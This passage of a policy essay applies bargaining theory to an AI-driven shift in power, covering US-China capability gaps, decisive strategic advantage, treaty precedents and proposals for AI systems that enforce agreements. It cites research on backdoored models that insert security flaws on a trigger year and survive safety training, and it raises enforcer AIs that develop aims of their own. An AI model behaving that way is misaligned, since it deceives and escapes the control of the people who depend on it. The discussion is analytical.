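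However, laboratory teams do not face voters. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2016) argue that leaders who want public approval take on the public's concern for fairness, which may matter as much as material considerations in decisions about war. A leader might then refuse terms that a self-interested cabinet would privately prefer to accept. This also weakens the lesson from the Indian villages, because even when a country has a great deal to lose by refusing, its leader may have more to lose by accepting, as Erzberger did.

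Governments have no standard of fairness as obvious as the equal split in the ultimatum game. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) notes that superpowers complain about allies who do not pay enough for the common defence, while fast-growing economies such as China object to bearing disproportionate costs to protect the environment, and each side appeals to a different idea of fairness. In 1919 many Germans judged the Treaty of Versailles against the Fourteen Points, while many French people judged it against the destruction in northern France. An offer can therefore seem generous to the country making it and insulting to the country receiving it.

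### Bargaining before a shift in power

In the ordinary ultimatum game, the two players meet once and neither becomes stronger. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Dustin Tingley (2011) had players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and he varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. Players wasted more of the resource in conflict when the game was likely to continue. Tingley had predicted this because a player who is about to become weaker has more to fear from a long game, although researchers usually expect people to cooperate more if they are likely to meet again.

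An invented example shows why. Two players divide 10 dollars each round. The stronger player would win a fight now with probability 0.8, but from the next round on, that probability falls to 0.2. A fight permanently reduces the money to 8 dollars a round, all of which goes to the winner. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.40 dollars a round on average. If the player keeps the peace, it can get at most 10 dollars now and 1.60 dollars in each later round, because its rival will then offer no more than the player could expect to win by fighting.

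| Chance that the game continues after each round | Expected number of rounds | Value of fighting now | Value of keeping the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.33 | 8.53 dollars | 10.53 dollars |
| 75 percent | 4 | 25.60 dollars | 14.80 dollars |

The player should take the 10 dollars if the future is short, but the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described means it should fight if the future is long.

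Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas (2014) found a similar pattern in a different game. Players could either share a prize but have to keep arming to protect their shares, or fight once, with the winner gaining the advantage in later rounds. More of them fought when the future mattered more, much as Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model predicts.

These experiments help separate two reasons for rejecting a settlement. A player who refuses 20 percent of a sum in the ultimatum game is usually angry about the offer, while a player who fights before losing strength need not be angry. But the players in these experiments knew exactly how power would shift. Governments almost never do, so they may fight over a decline that never comes or overlook one that does.

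### Refusing terms and breaking them later

When a responder accepts an offer in the ultimatum game, the experimenter pays both players and the game ends, but a government that accepts peace terms still has to carry them out, often for years. In the game, the German vote to sign the Treaty of Versailles would count as accepting a low offer. Three and a half years later, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations payments.

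Employment is a closer comparison, because a worker who accepts a wage still decides every day how hard to work. Fehr and Charness report laboratory and workplace evidence that unequal pay can harm morale and that employees resist wage cuts. A defeated state that has signed a settlement can likewise deliver late, hide weapons or do the minimum. Refusal rates in the ultimatum game do not measure this resistance, so they may understate how much trouble unfair terms cause.

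Fehr and Schmidt's model can be extended to a loser deciding whether to keep the terms. Suppose a new war would cost each side the same amount c, and the loser's chance of winning is p. On average the war would leave the loser 1 − 2p behind the winner, and the terms leave it 1 − 2s behind. The loser keeps the terms as long as

s ≥ p − c / (1 + 2α)

If α is 0.5, the cost of war counts half as much as it would for a purely self-interested loser, the same reduction as in the example of the humiliated loser. The harsh terms therefore again last 2.5 years instead of 5. The generous terms did not humiliate the loser, but they still leave it behind the winner, so they now last 9.2 years instead of 11.7. The dislike of being behind shortens both settlements by 2.5 years, which is half of the harsh peace but only about a fifth of the generous one.

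The loser in this example would sign the harsh terms because a war at that point would leave it worse off. It breaks them later because its chances in a war have improved, though its sense of fairness hasn't changed. The same preferences can therefore lead a state to refuse an offer or to break an agreement, depending on its power, so testing when offers are refused is little help in predicting when agreements will be broken.

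Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) studied whether people follow a rule more willingly if they have chosen it. Their players could cooperate or cheat. Small groups voted on whether to adopt a rule that made it unprofitable to cheat a cooperative partner. A computer then either followed the vote or decided at random whether the rule applied. The same rule produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer imposed it.

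People who vote for a rule may be more cooperative to begin with, so the researchers compared players who had voted the same way, some in groups that got the rule by voting and others in groups that got it from the computer. The remaining difference is good evidence that choosing a rule affects behaviour directly.

The result supports negotiated settlements, but it does not carry over easily to peace treaties. The rule in the experiment helped all players equally, whereas peace terms usually take from one side and give to the other. The computer also had nothing to gain by imposing the rule. People might resent the same rule more if a rival had dictated it, which would make the advantage of choice larger between states. Or they might care so much about their losses that having had a say would make little difference.

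Erik Kimbrough, Jared Rubin and colleagues (2015) studied broken agreements more directly in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*. Their players could settle a dispute through a non-binding procedure, so a player who disliked the result could ignore it and fight. Many kept to the result anyway. Players who had chosen the procedure kept to its result more reliably, but only if choosing it had cost them something. There was still more conflict when the procedure cost something than when it was free or compulsory, because fewer players used it.

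A side that pays to enter an agreement may value it more as a result, or it may have meant to keep it all along. The experiment also leaves out a change of government, like Germany's after Locarno, because the same players made an agreement and later decided whether to keep it.

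## Whether a lasting AI lead would make imposed terms enforce themselves

A loser may resent a settlement and still keep to it indefinitely if it never gets a better option. In the bargaining model, even a humiliated loser that counts only half of the losses a war would bring keeps to the settlement, as long as its chance of winning a new war stays low enough. Chile has been strong enough to keep Bolivia in this position since the 1880s, but the Allies lost that advantage over Germany in less than twenty years.

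A country far ahead in AI might hope to keep such an advantage over every rival. It would need a lasting lead, a way to catch cheating, protection against retaliation by weaker nuclear-armed states, and governments that still want to enforce the terms decades later.

### How far apart the leading countries are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 has come from the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, whose developers control access. For each day from January to late May, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so the result is also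 a rough guide to China's position.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking skills, which are closer to military power. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and it got as far on the 32-step attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer cyber comparison, from October, which used GLM-5.3.

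The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a different kind of estimate, in which Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark.

| Comparison | Period | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
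| Open and closed models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, one benchmark | October 2026 | 3 percent of the score, down from 15 percent earlier in the year | The Business Times |

The percentage is the least useful of these figures. Once a test becomes easy for the leading models, their scores bunch together, so a model can be 3 percent behind and still fail at things the leader can do. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026 the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one had 47 on an index covering a wider range of tests. The Chinese lag could grow to nine months, according to the same article, because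 the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries.

The estimated gaps in months may be too small, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers do not always release their best models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

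These comparisons also leave out chips. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of computing power in the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that China's advantages in electricity, data and trained engineers matter much less than its shortage of advanced chips and memory. On this evidence, the American position is stronger than China's lag of a few months suggests.

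The lead might be smaller in military use. Segal notes that China has spent a decade building ways to move civilian technology quickly into its army, while the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Suppose American models are 7 months ahead, but the American armed forces take 24 months to put a new model to use and the Chinese take 15. Chinese forces would then be using an equally capable model 2 months before American forces.

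The American lead in models has lasted more than three years but has not let the United States dictate terms to China. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which many American manufacturers need, and the United States agreed to lower some of the tariffs. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### Whether a small lead compounds

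Patell and Guest think a small lead could become a large one if AI speeds up AI research. Segal writes that countries such as India and Japan might then never catch up.

The same lag in time can produce different gaps in ability. Suppose two countries follow the same path seven months apart. If ability doubles every seven months, the leader's models are always twice as capable. If research speeds up and ability doubles every month for seven months, the same lag leaves the leader's models 128 times as capable. The leader's advantage would be largest during this fast phase. If progress then hit a limit, the follower would reach it seven months later.

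A lead that compounds in this way therefore lasts only if the fast phase never ends or the leader uses it to stop the follower. Suppose the leader dictates harsh terms and progress then stops. The follower needs 7 months to match the leader's models and 36 more to turn them into military forces. Over those 43 months, its chance of winning a war rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.50. If the follower's losses from a war would be 15, as in the earlier bargaining example, terms that leave it 10 out of 100 would last about 16 months, and terms that leave it 30 would last about 38 months.

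To do better, the leader would have to include terms that keep the follower behind, such as requiring it to hand over its chips or close its largest data centres. These are the modern equivalent of surrendering fortresses, and a follower that expected such demands might attack first.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet Union still had no bomb when it blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

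The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than one might expect. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons, but the American government never made that threat. The case is therefore not evidence of whether dictated terms would have held, but it does suggest that a leader may not dictate terms even while its advantage is greatest.

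The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by the middle of 1953. Soviet scientists built one four years earlier, partly because spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given them the design of an American bomb. A leader that does not know when its lead will end cannot tell how long harsh terms will be safe.

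An AI leader's capabilities can also leak to rivals. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several Chinese companies deny having relied on it. Even with Fuchs's design, the Soviet Union needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas anyone who copies a model needs only enough suitable chips to run it.

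### Catching a loser that cheats

Terms that limit a rival's AI are hard to check, as the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Nuclear programmes need special plants that serve few other purposes, so inspectors know where to look. But military and civilian AI can use the same software and chips, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks.

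A government that refuses such inspections in a negotiation might accept them from a country that had just beaten it. Very capable AI could also help the leader search satellite images and intercepted messages for hidden data centres. But as AISI points out, releasing an open model is permanent, and no inspector could remove the copies people had already downloaded. Such models are also cheap to run. An attempt at the simulated network attack cost about 85 dollars with a leading closed model and 1.19 dollars with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

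Poor inspection also endangers a loser that complies. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq destroyed most of its stocks that year, but in secret and without proper records, so it could not prove it had done so. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed. An AI leader would find it even harder than the inspectors in Iraq did to confirm that a loser had complied, because a model can fit on a few hard drives.

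### A weaker state with nuclear weapons

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an AI leader would need protection against nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest write that the leader would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions to all hold. They draw on Mitre and colleagues, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and Coates, who concludes that these conditions make a country unlikely to gain a decisive advantage by being the only one with powerful AI.

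The bargaining theorist James Fearon similarly thinks, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI will neither allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear state nor produce a perfect defence. The attacker could never test the whole operation, and the defender can build decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its controls off computer networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

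A rough calculation shows how hard it would be for an AI leader to block a rival's nuclear retaliation. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads, about as many as China is thought to have. The leader's first strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, and its defences stop 90 percent of the rest. Each warhead then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one does is about 45 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, the leader would have to cut each warhead's chance to about 1 in 60,000. The calculation treats each warhead's fate as independent, but if the leader missed a submarine, many warheads could get through together.

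The weaker state could also do damage without nuclear weapons. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A leader with better models could repair its software faster, but a country months behind could still hurt the leader.

Nuclear weapons protect a state best against terms that threaten its survival. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a tariff or a lost market, so the leader could make many demands that are each too small to provoke one. In the 1990s Russia had thousands of warheads and a collapsing economy. It objected to Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joining NATO, but they joined in 1999. A nuclear-armed loser might therefore have to accept many of the leader's terms, though fewer than a disarmed one would.

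The doubts about a decisive advantage may not reassure rivals. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If a government feared that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it might attack first even if the fear was baseless.

### AI systems as enforcers

A leader able to enforce its terms may stop wanting to. A country's aims can change because new people take office, or because the same people want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest call one version of this the type shift problem. They worry about a restrained leader turning aggressive, but a leader can also become less willing to enforce its terms, as Britain did after the Treaty of Versailles.

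AI might remove this weakness. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors think differently. A digital system can store exact copies of its instructions in many places, compare them to correct errors, and restart an earlier version to check whether the current one has changed. However, the paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up an institution to preserve the goals and have given it the strength to defend itself. An AI leader that dictated terms would have to supply that strength alone.

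Others have proposed AI enforcers for agreements between rivals. States cannot rely on each other's promises partly because no higher authority punishes states that break them. Two governments could give control of some weapons to an AI system that follows agreed rules and acts against whichever side breaks them. Each side would then need to trust the system rather than the other side's future leaders. This could solve the winner's commitment problem as well as the loser's, because the winner could not demand more later.

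A loser would gain much less from the proposal if the leader built and controlled the system. The system would then work like a permanent occupation army, and the leader could still rewrite its rules. A leader already far ahead would have little reason to share control.

Even a shared system would be hard to verify. Engineers cannot yet reliably tell how a model will behave by examining its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so each side would worry that the other had sabotaged it. This worry is reasonable. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

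Supporters answer that the two sides could train the system together, keep joint custody of it and inspect it with their own AI systems. They say the checks need not be perfect, since each side only has to prefer the agreement to its alternative. That is a fair point about any treaty, but a mistake is worse here because an enforcer that fails, or that has developed aims of its own, controls weapons, while an inspector who fails only misses a violation. If the chance of such an enforcer failure were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one over fifty years would be about 40 percent.

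Permanent rules can also become a burden to the side that wrote them. The United States dropped its harsh policy for Germany in 1947 because it wanted West Germany as an ally. The naval limits of 1922 focused on battleships, which mattered much less once aircraft carriers had proved effective. An enforcer that never changed its rules would have made both settlements worse, but if the rules could change, the parties would again have to settle who decides on the changes.

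### A technology gap fixed by treaty

The closest precedent for terms that fix a technology gap in law is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they can use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

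The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they could not dictate it. Other governments won a disarmament promise and a 25-year limit, after which members would decide whether to extend the treaty. They extended it indefinitely in 1995. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

*No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as one of the most widely adhered-to security treaties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency has found that Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria broke their inspection agreements. North Korea is the only country to have left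 the treaty. It withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have their own reasons to comply. Germany and Japan could probably build a bomb, but they rely on American protection. The treaty also binds each member's neighbours, so a country that gives up nuclear weapons gets the same commitment from them in return. Terms that limited only a defeated rival's AI would offer that rival nothing comparable.

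Enforcement has made the bargain look worse to some governments. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO bombed it in 2011. North Korea left the treaty and built weapons, and no one has attacked it. The United States and Israel have bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were subject to inspection. A government that compares these cases could easily conclude that leaving is safer than staying.

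The members review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026, after four weeks. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that it was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran, and that Iran objected to that wording and to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

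Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) describes the proposed document as very modest and finds that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but do little to follow through.

The NPT has preserved an unequal arrangement for 56 years, even though the five recognized nuclear states have not done what they promised in return. The treaty is weaker evidence about AI, because enriched uranium is much harder to make, copy and hide than software. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and the leading countries may be able to keep their lead in chips for longer than in software.

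### Terms that cannot be overturned and terms that the loser accepts

If an AI leader met all four conditions, its terms would last whether or not anyone accepted them. The Soviet Union had something close to that position in the Baltic states, which it annexed in 1940. Armed resistance there ended in the 1950s, and for more than three decades Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had no realistic way to leave. They began to break away as soon as Soviet power weakened, and all three were independent by September 1991.

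In 1955 Austria accepted a different Soviet demand, agreeing to become permanently neutral so that Soviet troops would leave. Nobody could have forced it to stay neutral after 1991, but it has never joined NATO. The two cases show that a peaceful decade under a dominant power reveals little about what will happen when its dominance ends. They do not show that consent alone made the difference, because neutrality was a much lighter burden than annexation and Austria gained its independence in exchange.

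The loser's acceptance of the terms matters more when an AI leader is less certain of keeping its lead. A leader that could count on staying ahead would need acceptance only to make the terms easier to enforce. But a leader with a 3 percent chance each year of losing its advantage would have about a 60 percent chance of losing it within thirty years. Once it did, the terms would last only if the other side preferred to keep them.

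## Terms agreed before an AI lead compared with terms dictated after it

A country that expects to pull ahead in AI can settle with its rivals beforehand or wait until it has the lead, when it can get better terms. If it settles early, it gives up part of what it might later have taken, and its rivals need some reason to believe it will keep the deal once it is strong enough to break it.

### Winning first and bargaining afterwards

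Two essays from 2024 argued for waiting. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain clear military superiority while offering to share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his comparison with Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

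In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the democracies offer China a deal once it was clear they would win decisively. China would stop competing and accept limits on the spread of advanced AI. In return, the democracies would share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

Both plans lower the rival's chance of winning a war and then raise its share of the benefits, so by the bargaining condition the terms should hold while the lead lasts. But sharing can shorten the lead. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes.

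The plans differ in how much power the signing government would lose. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Amodei also wanted to use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies, which would help democratize them. China might gain from such a bargain while the Communist Party lost power, but the Party would decide whether to accept it. Goemans's work on leaders suggests a government in that position would resist even terms that were good for the country. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would avoid this problem if China believed it.

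Amodei has since come to favor negotiating about safety now, but not about who leads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up, and that democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He still wants the democracies to stay ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomed a new American-Chinese hotline for AI incidents but repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

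Aschenbrenner has since run an investment fund and does not appear to have revised his plan in public.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, because nobody yet knows how to control the systems that the winner of such a race would have built. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, a question that bears more directly on how long the terms would last.

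### Sharing the future while the winner is unknown

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the case for settling early in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The essay compares an early deal to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before the house burns down.

In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each has an even chance of winning.

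On average this gamble yields about 5,000 units, the same as an even split. But Forethought assumes that both governments are averse to risk and value every tenfold increase equally, which economists call logarithmic utility. With base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units has a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0, so the gamble has an average value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each government should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000.

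If a country's chance of winning is p, its gamble is worth 10^(4p) guaranteed units. The gain from making a deal is 10,000 minus the combined value of the two countries' gambles.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Gain from a deal | Would the leader accept an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | Yes |
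| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | No |

In the bottom row, a deal is still possible, but the leader could leave the other side with little more than 1 unit out of 10,000, which amounts to dictating terms.

Neither side can expect the odds to move in its favour, because if it did, it would already have raised its estimate. News will still move the odds one way or the other. If the odds are even today and either side will have a 90 percent chance a year from now, the gain from a deal falls from 9,800 to 6,016 over that year. Forethought shows that the expected gain shrinks with waiting, whatever the starting odds.

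This measure exaggerates the harm from delay, since a later deal would still divide all 10,000 units. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance today, and the two countries always divide the gain equally. A deal now would give it 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait, and the American chance moves to 90 or 70 percent with equal probability, waiting is worth 6,091 guaranteed units to the United States and 3,759 to China. The United States would rather wait than accept 5,789, but both would be better off if China offered it 6,150 today. If they are sure to make a deal later, waiting would lose them only about 150 units in total, and the greater danger is that they never make one.

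The same numbers also support the case for winning first. A winner with 10,000 units could give the loser 100, ten times what it controls today, and keep 99 percent. If both governments trusted the eventual winner to do this, the gamble would be worth about 1,000 units to each instead of 100, which is still far less than an even split.

Much depends on the governments' attitudes to risk. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would see no difference between the gamble and the even split. Forethought's assumption is reasonable for a country that could lose its independence, but leaders may not think that way. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing down, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

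Forethought also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each thought it had an 80 percent chance, each would demand at least 1,585 units, and many splits would satisfy both. At 95 percent each, they would demand at least 12,620 units between them, and no split could satisfy both.

### Why the eventual leader might break an early deal

If two countries agree on 5,000 units each and one of them later has a 95 percent chance of taking everything, breaking the deal is worth 6,310 units to it. In this example, the stronger country is tempted to break the deal once its chance reaches about 92.5 percent. The commitment problem in an early deal is therefore that the stronger side may break it. This risk grows as the lead widens, while dictated terms are threatened when the lead narrows.

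Sanctions and a bad reputation would do little to stop a country that was about to become stronger than all the others combined. Forethought considers several remedies, which countries could combine.

Under *balanced growth*, both countries expand in proportion, and each retaliates as soon as the other gets ahead of the agreed path. Cooperation can last if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Forethought cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that neither could attack without suffering retaliation. Balanced growth directly addresses the commitment problem because, by Powell's reasoning, small shifts in power do not justify a war. But a country might build the decisive technology in secret, which is easier with AI than with missile defences.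 The 1972 treaty also ended after power had shifted. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

Expiry dates make a deal easier to sign. The two countries could agree on the resources likely to matter in the next 20 years and negotiate the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But the stronger country will get better terms at the renewal, so both may start racing to get ahead before the old deal ends. An early deal that expires just after one side has pulled ahead gives the other little protection.

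Under *self-commitment*, a government would hand some decisions to AI systems that carry out the deal even if that government later objects. A system could answer each breach with a proportionate penalty, making it a more flexible version of Dead Hand, the Soviet arrangement for launching missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. It could also damage its own country's assets if that country broke the deal. The other side would still have to confirm that the system would do this, which is as hard as verifying any AI enforcer.

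Such devices could let a leader promise restraint, but they would also let the leader or its rival commit to an ultimatum. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI agents that make commitments before they negotiate. If one has committed to accepting no less than half of a resource and the other to demanding 70 percent, they cannot agree, and a conflict may follow.

Forethought is unsure whether a deal of this size would hold, but is more hopeful than not. Balanced growth looks like the strongest remedy because it leaves neither side much to gain from a breach. It depends on inspection, which the two countries would have to set up before either knew who was winning.

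### Promising restraint without a deal

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do on its own to convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. If the leader offers to share wealth after winning, its rivals need the same kind of trust, because once they have stopped competing they cannot make the leader pay.

Most sacrifices a country could make to prove its good intentions prove nothing here, because a country that plans to dominate would make them too. Suppose that a country loses 30 by demonstrating restraint, would lose 50 if a rival attacked, and would gain 200 by dominating the rival. A restrained country accepts the loss of 30 to avoid the attack. A country that plans to dominate has even more reason to accept it, because an attack would also take away its chance to dominate, and it still comes out 170 ahead.

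A penalty helps only if a country suffers it for breaking its promise, and in this example it would have to be at least 200. Few penalties would stay that large because of the power shift, and voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Patell and Guest suggest putting something valuable in escrow with a third party, which can keep or destroy it if the owner breaks its word. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize the chips. A leader with overwhelming force might take them back first, but it would then have to strike two places at once.

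They also discuss automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres after a first strike. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The deal's history is discouraging for weaker states, because no automatic penalty followed when the United States abandoned it in 2018, but the mechanism restored the sanctions on Iran in 2025.

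A more ambitious approach is to remove the option to attack, using what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. AI systems could be built without the abilities needed to overwhelm another country, or built to refuse to use them. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that would fire only in response to aggression. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace.

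If rivals could be certain of such guarantees, the type shift problem would disappear, since it would not matter who took office later. But rivals would need proof that the United States had no hidden systems without these limits and was building none. Active shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, with sensors that neither side could fool. The limits would also have to survive in every later generation of AI, including those that earlier generations helped to build. An AI that could not contribute to weapons might also be unable to contribute to much useful science.

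For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that are each weak alone, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave and giving Congress more control over first strikes.

### Attacking before the terms arrive

A rival that expects the leader to dictate terms may attack while it still can. In Patell and Guest's model, it does not attack if the chance that the leader will turn on it is no higher than its loss from war divided by its loss from subjugation. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from subjugation, the limit is 20 percent.

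Suppose the rival sees a 70 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and a 40 percent chance that it would then abuse it. The combined chance is 28 percent, which in this example is high enough for the rival to attack. If measures of restraint lower the second figure to 25 percent, the combined chance falls to 17.5 percent and the rival waits, so the measures can prevent a war without fully convincing the rival. If the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible and puts the first figure at 30 percent, the combined chance is 12 percent even without those measures, and it also waits.

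In the model, an attack always stops the leader. If it worked only half the time, the rival would lose 20 from the war and, on average, another 14 from the remaining danger, for a total of 34. It would lose only 28 by waiting, so it would not attack.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr answers that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, so each would watch the other for signs of danger and could easily misread them.

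Mazarr also expects AI to advance in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one country control. He proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, stay well informed about them, and make their own infrastructure hard to disable. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden jump might still act rashly.

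One precedent supports his doubts about attacks. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, and decided against it, although the United States was far stronger.

Aschenbrenner hoped an offer to China would head off a last attempt at sabotage. But his offer would come only once the outcome was clear, and an attack would be most useful before then. A rival would therefore have to decide whether to attack without knowing how generous the terms would be. Announcing them early would help only if the rival believed the winner would keep to them.

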